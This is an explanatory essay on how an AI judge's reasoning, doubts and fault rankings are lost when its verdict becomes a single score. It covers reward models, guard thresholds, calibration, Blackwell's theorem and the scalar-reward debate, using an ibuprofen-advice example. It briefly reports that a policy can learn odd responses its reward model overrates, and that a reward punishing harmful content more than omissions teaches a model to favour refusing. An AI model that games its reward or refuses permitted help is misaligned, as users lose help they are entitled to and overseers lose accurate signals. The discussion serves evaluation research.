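# How information is lost when AI judgments are compressed into scores for other systems

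## What an AI judgment contains and who uses its score

An AI *judge* is a language model that assesses an answer, an action, or a message from another system. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, while a judge can grade millions of outputs. A judgment can include a verdict, reasons, doubts, and a list of faults, but the software that acts on it, the *consumer*, usually receives only one number, the *score*. The *interface* is the format in which the judgment passes from the judge to the consumer.

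### A 4 out of 5

A woman asks a health chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. She already takes a blood-pressure tablet that combines losartan with a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed salt and water. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen helps with back pain and that she should take it with food, stay under a certain daily dose, and stop after a few days. An AI judge reads the question and the reply and writes that the reply is clear and mostly right but lacks a warning about the kidneys. It adds that it could not check the dose because it had no drug reference. The assessment ends with "4 out of 5", and the system that uses the score receives only the 4.

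The missing warning appears in Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand advice page for patients, which says that adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen to this pair of drugs can damage the kidneys. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, counted 20.0 cases of acute kidney injury per 1,000 person-years among Japanese patients who added such a painkiller, compared with 9.6 among those who did not. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, later traced most of the risk to combining the painkiller with the diuretic. The risk over one short course is small. Of the 41,904 patients in the 2025 cohort, 54 developed the injury, with a median follow-up of seven days. One careful grader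 could therefore defend a 4 for overall quality, and another could defend a 2 for safety.

The bare 4 omits how sure the judge was, why it chose 4, what it could not check, and which fault matters most.

A score can hide how sure the judge was. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeMoE* that two judges can both report a 4 when one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty, the judge's ignorance of what experts would say and real disagreement among the experts, which more labelling cannot remove. If pharmacists disagree about how much a missing kidney warning should lower the score, a better judge would still face that disagreement. Asking the judge how confident it is is a weak remedy. In the same paper, a frontier model judged dice whose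 true bias the experimenters knew, and its stated confidence did not indicate its actual error.

A score also omits the reasons for a judgment. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one of a response that is redundant but correct and one of a response that is compact but full of typos, which may both become 0.8. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' annotations with the judgments of three language models that checked chatbot answers to patients' questions for dangerous omissions. Where model and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same core omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their concerns had nothing in common. A consumer that sees only the verdicts would count all of these cases as agreement.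 The percentages carry some error of their own, because a language model, GPT-5 Mini, sorted the pairs of explanations.

Knowing what the judge could not check is useful because somebody can often check it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a framework in which an uncertain judge searches the web and, if the doubt remains, withholds its verdict and flags the case for a person. Such a search would suit the dose in the painkiller answer, but a consumer that receives only a 4 has no reason to start one.

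The most serious loss may be the ranking of faults. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the answer left out the decisive provision of the law. Claude 4.6 Opus noticed the same omission and gave 5.5; two other AI judges gave 6 and 5.5. Those scores are close to the human average of about 5.3, a grade none of the three examiners would have given. The examiners disagreed about how much the omission should count, and a mid-range score hides that disagreement.

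### Three kinds of judge

The judge in the painkiller case is a *prompted language model*, a general-purpose model that receives the material, instructions and perhaps a scale, and writes its assessment as text. It generates both the score and the words as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. When the assessment reaches the place for the score, the probabilities might be 0.05 for "2", 0.30 for "3", 0.50 for "4" and 0.15 for "5". These probabilities make up the *score distribution*. If the software picks the most likely token, the consumer gets a 4 but not the information that the other scores had a combined probability of 0.50.

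The average of that distribution is 3.75. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Yes-or-no verdicts lose more information, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes or no as a one-bit degradation of the probabilities behind it. The score distribution is also an imperfect record of doubt, because a judge that reasons in prose first has mostly decided before it gives the score. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict token in such a judge only copies a decision already made in the text.

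A *reward model* is a model that developers train on preferences to give each response a number for use in training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and put in its place a small component that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the labels:

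P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If r_A is higher by 1, the chance that people prefer A is 73%; if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. A reward of 4 for the painkiller answer therefore has no meaning until it is compared with the reward for another answer to the same question. This type of judge also writes no assessment, so the interface has no reasons to drop. The human raters' reasons were lost earlier, when the raters reduced them to a preference. Some newer reward models write a critique before the number, but Luo and colleagues note that training typically discards it.

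A *guard model* is a classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weights guard that reads a chatbot's response as it appears. For each token, the guard outputs a probability that the response so far is unsafe. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a verdict, counting the response as unsafe once the probability reaches 0.975 at a single token or 0.70 at two in a row. The application then decides what to do with the response. Some guards also have a category between safe and unsafe, such as the "controversial" label in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

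The painkiller answer would probably pass a guard of this type, because Lenin and colleagues define harmful content as text whose presence makes a response unsafe, and this answer's fault is that it leaves something out. This gap matters in medicine. *IatroBench* (2026) cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of all clinical errors were omissions.

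### Four consumers

Some systems generate several answers, have a judge score each one, and show the user the answer with the highest score. Suppose two drafts of the painkiller answer both get a 4, but one reads well and lacks the kidney warning, while the other includes the warning and rambles. The system breaks the tie arbitrarily, although comparing the judge's full assessments would show which draft is better. Developers also select answers this way when they prepare training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists data filtering and rejection sampling (generating many responses and training on the best) among the uses of a reward model.

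**Training a policy.** The *policy* is the model in training, and the score tells the training algorithm which of its responses to make more likely. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that most later work builds on:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them.
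2. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The policy, which starts as the model from step 1, answers new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score higher.

Step 3 maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to give odd responses that the reward model overrates. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A language model can also replace the people in step 2, which is cheaper but may carry that model's biases into the policy.

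Training turns a small loss of information in one judgment into a pattern in the model's behavior. If answers like the painkiller one keep earning high rewards, the policy becomes more likely both to write clear prose and to skip the warning, because a single number rewards the whole answer. The opposite error is also possible. *IatroBench* argues that a reward that penalizes dangerous content heavily and omissions hardly at all teaches a model to favor refusing to answer.

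**A system that blocks content** compares the score with a threshold, and its action depends only on which side the score falls. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it got at least 4 on a five-point scale of potential harm. If the painkiller judge had used that scale, its 4 would have let the answer through. A second number can allow a third outcome. The guard described in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if the uncertainty is 0.45 or more and lets the rest pass.

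**Informing another agent.** Here the score becomes an input to further work. One agent might ask a judge about the painkiller answer, see the 4, and pass the answer to a second agent that writes patient leaflets. The leaflet agent receives no sign that anyone doubted the dose. A *handoff* is a point like this, where one component passes a result to another to build on. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey what happens to signs of doubt at handoffs. They observe that a score good enough for ranking cases by likely error may be too unstable for deciding automatically whether to proceed. They add that human oversight later in the process cannot restore a signal that the software has already dropped.

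The same score of 4 can therefore lead to a random choice, a small change in a model's habits, a pass, or an unwarranted assumption in someone else's leaflet, depending on what uses it. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) rightly concludes that validity is a property of the judge together with the rule that uses its score, so testers can learn little about the system from the judge's accuracy alone.

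### Why the interface is usually one number

Scores have advantages over written judgments. A number is small enough to store and send easily, and any program can read it. Software can sort a million scores, average them across judges or test questions, and compare this month's average with last month's. Nobody knows how to average written judgments this way. For some decisions, a single number is also all the consumer could use, and decision theory can determine fairly exactly when this is so.

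Reinforcement learning adds a historical reason for using scores. Its algorithms maximise an expected total, so they need numbers. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Luo and colleagues quote, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single received signal. The hypothesis dates from a time when learning algorithms could not use written criticism. Language models can, so Luo and colleagues think compressing judgments into scores is worth reconsidering. They also note that scores from different tasks rarely share a scale, because a high score is easier to earn on a simple sum than on a hard programming problem, and this imbalance biases training on a mixture of the two.

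### Calibration and resolution

Two properties decide how much a consumer can get out of a score, and people often confuse them. Both apply most directly to probabilities, so suppose the judge now reports the probability that an answer contains every important warning. (A "4 out of 5" predicts nothing definite until someone says what it is a prediction of.)

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the judge gives each of fifty answers about medicines a 0.8 probability of containing every important warning. If pharmacists find that forty do, the judge is calibrated at 0.8. If they find that only twenty-five do, it is overconfident.

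*Resolution* is how far a set of predictions separates cases that turn out differently. If eighty of a hundred answers are complete, a judge that reports 0.8 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the twenty incomplete ones. Another judge reports 0.95 for eighty answers, of which seventy-six are complete, and 0.2 for the other twenty, of which four are complete. This judge is just as well calibrated, and it also has resolution. A pharmacist with time to read only twenty answers could read those scored 0.2 and find sixteen of the twenty incomplete ones.

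Systems differ in how much they rely on a score's ranking of cases and on its level. Picking the best of several answers depends on the ranking, so adding 0.1 to every score would leave the winner unchanged. A blocking threshold also depends on the level, because the same shift would move cases across it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model LLaDA-Guard is only competitive with its rivals at ranking unsafe examples but has the best results of the group at a fixed threshold, and attributes this advantage to a more usable score.

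Better results at the threshold can also be mistaken for better judgment. DeLucia and colleagues changed the prompt of one judge, Llama 3.3-70B, by adding worked examples and an instruction to look for omissions. On one set of medical answers, the judge's F1, which combines the share of incomplete answers caught with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.75. The judge was flagging more answers, but its ability to rank complete answers above incomplete ones barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

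## Deciding whether a single number is enough

A designer can test whether a score is enough by imagining that the consumer receives the whole judgment instead, with its reasons, doubts and probabilities. If the consumer would still choose the same action every time, the score loses nothing that matters, even if it omits nearly everything in the judgment. If the action would sometimes change, the loss is the payoff the consumer misses in those cases.

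Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5. The judge is certain that answer A is a 3. Answer B rests on a claim the judge couldn't check, so B is equally likely to be a 1 or a 5. Both answers have a mean of 3. The consumer chooses which answers to publish. It earns 1 point for each published answer rated 3 or more, loses 4 for each published 1, and earns nothing for an answer it holds back. (Assume that no answer is a 2.) Publishing A earns 1 point, while publishing B has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. If the consumer sees the whole judgment, it publishes A and holds back B.

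With only the mean, the consumer has to treat answers A and B alike. If half the answers that score 3 resemble A and half resemble B, publishing all of them loses 0.25 per answer on average, so the consumer does best to hold them all back and gain nothing. It therefore forgoes the 0.5 per answer it would have gained with the whole judgment.

A system that only ranks answers by mean quality loses nothing by using the score, because A and B tie under the full judgment too. But a system that collects outstanding answers and can easily discard bad ones should take B, which, unlike A, might be a 5.

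The publisher's problem comes from the choice of number. If the judge sent the probability that the answer is at least a 3, the consumer would receive 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and publishing would have a positive expected payoff whenever that probability was above 0.8. The judge could also apply the payoffs and send the expected results, +1 for A and −1.5 for B. Averaging the quality before applying the payoffs is safe only if the payoff rises in a straight line with quality. Here it doesn't, because a 5 has no higher payoff than a 3, while a 1 has a large negative payoff.

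### Sufficient statistics and lost information

Statisticians call a summary of some data a *sufficient statistic* for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data adds nothing about that quantity. For repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order in which they came up is irrelevant to the bias. In the case of a judge, let S be the unknown state of the answer, X the whole judgment, and T the score computed from X. The score is sufficient for S if, for every judgment that can occur,

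P(S | X) = P(S | T)

When the score is sufficient for S, a consumer whose payoff depends only on S and its own action has the same beliefs about S, and so the same best action, whether it receives the score or the judgment. Sufficiency is stricter than the designer's test because it covers every consumer concerned with S, not just one. The mean in the publishing example is not sufficient, because a mean of 3 can occur with no chance of a bad answer or with a 50% chance.

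Whether a single number is enough depends largely on what the designer puts into S. A consumer that can only publish or withhold the painkiller answer needs the probability that it is safe. A consumer that repairs answers needs the specific fault, the missing kidney warning, which a probability of "unsafe" cannot identify, however accurate it is.

The *data processing inequality* covers what happens after the loss. It applies whenever the score depends on the state only through the judgment, which gives a chain S → X → T. Then

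I(S; T) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The two sides are equal exactly when T is sufficient. In the even mix of answers like A and B, the full judgment carries about 0.31 bits about whether the answer is a 1. The mean carries none, since it is always 3. No calculation on the score can bring those bits back. The consumer can still look elsewhere, by rereading the answer or asking a second judge, and the inequality does not limit what it finds there.

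### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Sufficiency is all or nothing, so it cannot rank two imperfect interfaces, which is the choice a designer usually faces. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines when one source of evidence is better than another for everybody. It treats each source as an *experiment*, a list of the probabilities with which the source gives each possible report in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first.

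QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, puts the result in matrix form. Let μ be a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each report. A second experiment ν is a *garbling* of μ if

ν = μQ

where Q is a matrix of probabilities for turning each report of μ into a report of ν, without any further look at the state. Blackwell's theorem is that μ serves every decision maker at least as well as ν if and only if ν is a garbling of μ. One half is easy, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain: anyone who has the report from μ can pass it through Q and then act as they would have acted on ν. The other half is hard. Blackwell proved it for two states in 1951, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

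The lecture's numbers fit a judge that checks whether answers are complete and gives one of three verdicts:

| State of the answer | "Complete" | "Unsure" | "Incomplete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incomplete | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the interface allows only two verdicts and a coin toss settles each "unsure", the judge appears to be right 75% of the time, whether or not the answer is complete. If half of all answers are complete, a verdict of "complete" has a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of being right with the three-way interface, but only a 75% chance with the two-way interface.

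A publisher that earns 1 for publishing a complete answer and loses 4 for publishing an incomplete one again needs a probability above 80% that the answer is complete. With three verdicts, it publishes the answers the judge calls complete and earns 0.10 per answer on average. With two verdicts, it never publishes and earns nothing. But a publisher that loses only 1 for an incomplete answer averages 0.25 per answer under either interface, so the same garbling doesn't reduce its earnings.

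Reducing a judgment to a score is always a garbling, so by the theorem no consumer can do better with the score than with the judgment. But the theorem assumes that the consumer makes the best possible use of whatever it receives and can read it without using resources. Neither assumption may hold for a language model that receives a page of critique. This is a reasonable argument for sending less, but it needs support from measurements of the particular consumer.

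Blackwell's 1951 paper also contains the best theoretical case for a single number. He proved that replacing any report with the probabilities it implies for each state, computed from equal starting odds, loses nothing in any decision problem. With two states, one probability determines the other. So for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer contains every important warning, a correct probability is enough for every consumer to whom only that question matters. Five quality levels require four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the rest.

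Under the same conditions, a probability from each of several judges is enough if their evidence is independent. Blackwell showed that reducing two independent experiments in this way and then combining them loses no information. Independence here means that, once the true state is fixed, one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. Two judges misled by the same confident sentence are not independent. Their two reports of 0.9 may be one piece of evidence counted twice, and the consumer would need to see their reasons to notice.

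Ranking interfaces by the number of bits they preserve can mislead. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture compares two experiments that we can again read as judges, this time of answers half of which are complete. The first judge flags half of the incomplete answers and never flags a complete one. The second certifies half of the complete answers and never certifies an incomplete one. Both have the same mutual information with the truth. But a consumer that changes its action when the probability of "complete" crosses 0.2 gains only from the first judge, while one that changes at 0.6 gains twice as much from the second as from the first.

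Rauh and colleagues give a sharper example, in which the expected payoff is 3/8 with the more informative signal and 1/2 with the less informative one. The more informative signal is good at detecting a state in which the choice of action doesn't matter.

### What calibration guarantees to a consumer

So far we have assumed that the judge's probabilities are correct, but real ones seldom are. Calibration is a weaker property that is enough for some purposes. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why using the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and being caught without it in the rain is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 0.1. Someone who has only a perfectly calibrated forecast should apply the same rule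 to the forecast, and their average loss will be exactly what the forecast implies.

The same reasoning applies to any consumer that maximises its expected payoff. If a calibrated judge gives some answers a 0.9 chance of being good, our first publisher earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per answer, just as if 0.9 were the true probability for every one. The publisher can act on the score without knowing how the judge arrived at it. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, treat being able to foresee one's losses in this way as one of two main reasons for calling calibrated predictions trustworthy, and they attribute usefulness to accuracy.

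The guarantee holds only if the consumer bases its decision on the score alone. Calibration is an average over all cases, and Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular medical history. A consumer that can identify a patient as part of this group should not treat the score as that patient's probability of disease. A stronger property, *multicalibration*, requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of many subgroups as well. Calibration on one task also may not carry over to another.

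Two perfectly calibrated judges can still be unequally useful, because they can differ in resolution. Suppose one answer in ten contains a dangerous error. The first judge gives every answer a 0.1 chance of containing one. The second gives a 0.5 chance to a fifth of the answers, half of which do contain an error, and 0 to the rest. Their *Brier scores*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for none), are different:

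- first judge: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- second judge: 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.05

How much money the second judge saves depends on the consumer's costs. Suppose a human review costs 1 and a missed error costs 4. With the first judge, the consumer has no reason to review anything, and errors cost 0.4 per answer. With the second judge, the consumer reviews the suspect fifth of answers, catches every error, and pays 0.2 per answer. If a missed error costs only 1.5, review is not worthwhile even for answers with a 0.5 probability of error, so the consumer pays 0.15 per answer with either judge.

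A badly calibrated score can also be good enough. Derr and colleagues discuss an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The predicted probabilities did not match actual graduation rates, even when averaged within each category, but the high-risk group did have the lowest graduation rate. The categories are therefore enough for a school that only wants to help the highest-risk group first, but using the probabilities to calculate a budget will give the wrong total.

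### The dispute over scalar reward

In all these examples, the consumer's payoff could be measured on a single scale. Critics of reinforcement learning question whether this is true of goals generally. Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single signal, has been disputed for two decades. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. In one illustration, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

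In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an agent with several conflicting objectives should receive a separate reward for each. Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum cannot select some sensible compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three drafts are scored for safety and usefulness, and the first gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. No choice of weights makes the balanced third draft win. The objection is correct, but it applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers in general. Scoring each draft by the lower of its two scores also produces a single number, and the balanced draft then wins.

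Strict priorities are harder to capture in a single number. If any reduction in the risk of harm, however small, outranks any gain in usefulness, no finite weight on safety is large enough. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that when priorities change, an agent that has seen the component scores can adapt almost at once, while one that has seen only totals has no information to guide it. This applies directly to interfaces that pass scores between systems.

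The formal work has moved the argument from whether the hypothesis is true to when it is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They list five conditions:

1. **Completeness:** of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
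2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

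The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they ensure that a single utility u exists for whole histories. The fifth allows the utility to split into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

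where t · h is step t followed by history h, and the better option is always the one with the higher expected u.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Suppose a company wants the most helpful chatbot that gives dangerous answers at most 1% of the time. It prefers a less helpful model with 0.5% dangerous answers to a more helpful one with 2%. If a third, harmless model handles half the traffic in each case, the overall rate with the more helpful model falls to 1%, which is within the limit. The company's preference then reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal for constrained problems generally.

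Completeness is equally open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a scalar reward rules out values that cannot be compared or traded against each other.

The fifth condition explains why Abel and colleagues (2021) found that a reward which depends only on the current state and action cannot express every preference between policies. One of their counterexamples has two states, and the acceptable policies are those that act differently in each, so whether an action is right depends on what the agent does in the other state. Consistent spelling is a similar goal. A document can use "colour" or "color" but not both. A reward that depends only on the current word cannot enforce this, but a judge that scores the finished document can. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough to guarantee a suitable reward if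 it may depend on the entire history.

The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one fixed policy, because a designer can assign a reward of +1 to each action that matches the policy and −1 to any other.

### Separating the goal from the evidence

These theorems concern whether a reward can represent preferences that somebody already has. For an interface, the question is whether one number can carry a fallible judge's evidence about how well an answer meets the goal. Writers often confuse these questions. Luo and colleagues present their example of the two critiques that both become 0.8 as evidence against Sutton's hypothesis, but their objection would hold even if the hypothesis were true, because a policy cannot determine from the 0.8 alone whether to cut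 the repetition or fix the typos, whatever the goal is.

The publishing example shows that a scalar goal does not make every scalar score sufficient. The consumer's payoff is always a single number (+1, −4 or 0), but relying on the mean score still loses it money because the mean is the wrong summary of the evidence. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness and the same remedy. For a learner that maximises expected reward, a constant −1.5 for publishing B is equivalent to +1 half the time and −4 the other half. A judge can therefore send the expected payoff without changing the training objective, as long as its probabilities stay right while the policy changes, whereas sending the expected quality would change the objective.

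Vamplew and colleagues raise a third problem, which is that a suitable reward may exist even if nobody can write it down. Describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" does not help an engineer build a reward signal that produces squirrel-like behavior.

Conversely, the evidence can fit in one number even when no scalar reward can express the goal. A company might want to publish as many answers as possible while keeping the expected share of dangerous ones at or below 1%. This limit violates independence, as in the chatbot example, but the company only needs to know the probability that each answer is dangerous. It can publish the safest answers first and stop before the average probability of the published answers passes 1%.

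## Getting a score out of a judge model

The score a designer gets from a judge model depends on the scale in the prompt, whether the model writes its reasoning before scoring, and how the software reads the score distribution.

### The scale

Coarse scales produce ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models separately rate the answers in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one answer. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer the higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the lower score in 7.4%, and the other 42.5% were ties. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while correct orderings rose to 61.2% and wrong ones to 11.7%. The finer scale therefore increased correct orderings by about 11 percentage points and wrong ones by about 4.

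A longer scale has fewer usable steps than it appears to, because judges crowd their scores near the top. In the same experiment, some of the strongest judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers GPT-4 had rejected.

The best scoring scale varies with the dataset and the judge. In their work on JudgeMoE, Liu and colleagues tried 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on 30 combinations of dataset and judge, and each scale came first at least once. A designer with some human labels can test which scale works best, but the gain may be small. Over 24 combinations, settings chosen on validation data had an average correlation of 0.187 with human scores on new data, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5.

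### Reasoning before the score

Asking a judge to explain itself before it gives a score seems like an obvious improvement, and it produces text that a consumer can use for repairs. But it also changes what the probabilities at the score mean. If r stands for a piece of reasoning the judge might write, then

P(score) = Σ_r P(r) · P(score | r)

Software that lets the judge write one explanation, r, and then reads the score probabilities gets only P(score | r). Suppose a judge mentions the missing kidney warning in half of its runs, and gives the painkiller answer a 2 when it does and a 4 when it doesn't. Each run ends with nearly all the probability on one score, although the judge gives each score half the time.

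Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the score distributions of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B narrowed when the models wrote a brief explanation before scoring. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 when it answered at once and 0.039 when it explained first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

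The narrowing often made the judges worse. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time, dropping the explanation raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% if the answers were compared by mean score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% if they were compared by most likely score. Across four judges, scoring without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons based on the mean. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, rising from 87.4% to 88.0% with the mean and falling from 85.1% to 84.0% with the most likely score.

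Explanations were more useful when a small judge only had to name the better of two answers. In that task, Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without one. All four judges date from 2023 or 2024 and wrote short explanations using a single prompt design, so these results are weak evidence about current models that reason at length. But the equation applies to any judge that reasons before answering, and designers can check its effect by running the same judgment several times.

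### The most likely score and the mean

Suppose a judge puts 55% on 4 and 45% on 5 for one answer, and 55% on 4 and 45% on 1 for another. The most likely score is 4 for both. The means are far apart:

- first answer: 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45
- second answer: 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.65

Whether the mean or the most likely score is better depends on how the consumer counts errors, and few consumers need to match the human score exactly. Liu and colleagues show that, if the judge's probabilities match how humans score, the mean gives the smallest expected squared error, while the most likely score has the best chance of an exact match.

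Most of the mean's advantage comes from ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and in those pairs the mean still favoured the right answer 72% of the time. Where the most likely scores differed, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that they were about as accurate as the mean. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs. Rounding the mean to a whole number worked much better on the long scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs. A designer whose interface accepts only whole numbers can therefore use a long scale and round the mean.

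Besides the mean, Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts from the mean a measure of how far the distribution extends below it. In the publishing example, this score leaves answer A (a certain 3) at 3 and lowers answer B (a 1 or a 5) to about 1.6, so the publisher could have told them apart. On RewardBench it raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. But those tests measure only which answer scores higher, and a consumer with a large penalty for bad answers might gain more.

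### TrustJudge and its theorem

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, offer a theorem about the information that the most likely score discards. Take two possible scores, s and t. For one answer the judge puts probability 1 − ε₁ on s and ε₁ on t, and for another it puts 1 − ε₂ on s and ε₂ on t. If ε₁ and ε₂ are different and both below one half, the most likely score is s for both answers, even though the judge is surer about one than about the other. The means are

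s + ε₁(t − s) and s + ε₂(t − s)

and these differ. With s = 4 and t = 1, for instance, a judge that is 90% sure of the 4 has a mean of 3.7, and one that is 55% sure has a mean of 2.65.

The theorem shows only that some distributions with the same most likely score have different means. Distributions with the same mean can still differ, so the paper overstates its result when it describes its method as preserving the judge's entropy (the spread of the distribution, measured in bits). For example, answers A and B both have a mean of 3, but the entropy is 0 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

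The most likely score can distinguish answers that have the same mean. Suppose the judge puts 50% on 4, 25% on 3 and 25% on 1 for another answer. Its mean is 3, the same as A's, but its most likely score is 4, while A's is 3. Neither number can replace the other. Liu and colleagues prove that the mean is guaranteed to keep all the information in the judge's distribution only when there are two possible scores.

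The TrustJudge method asks the judge for a score out of 100, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. The experiments measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own choices when it compared the same answers in pairs, including cases where it scored two answers equally but preferred one. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs conflicted when it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, compared with 14.89% under TrustJudge. G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights each score by its probability, already provided most of this improvement, with conflicts in 15.77% of pairs.

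The method's formula, as printed, applies an exponential to the probabilities before rescaling them. If a judge assigned all its probability to 5 on a five-point scale, the formula would give a score of about 3.5. Dividing each score's probability by the total probability of all allowed scores avoids this distortion.

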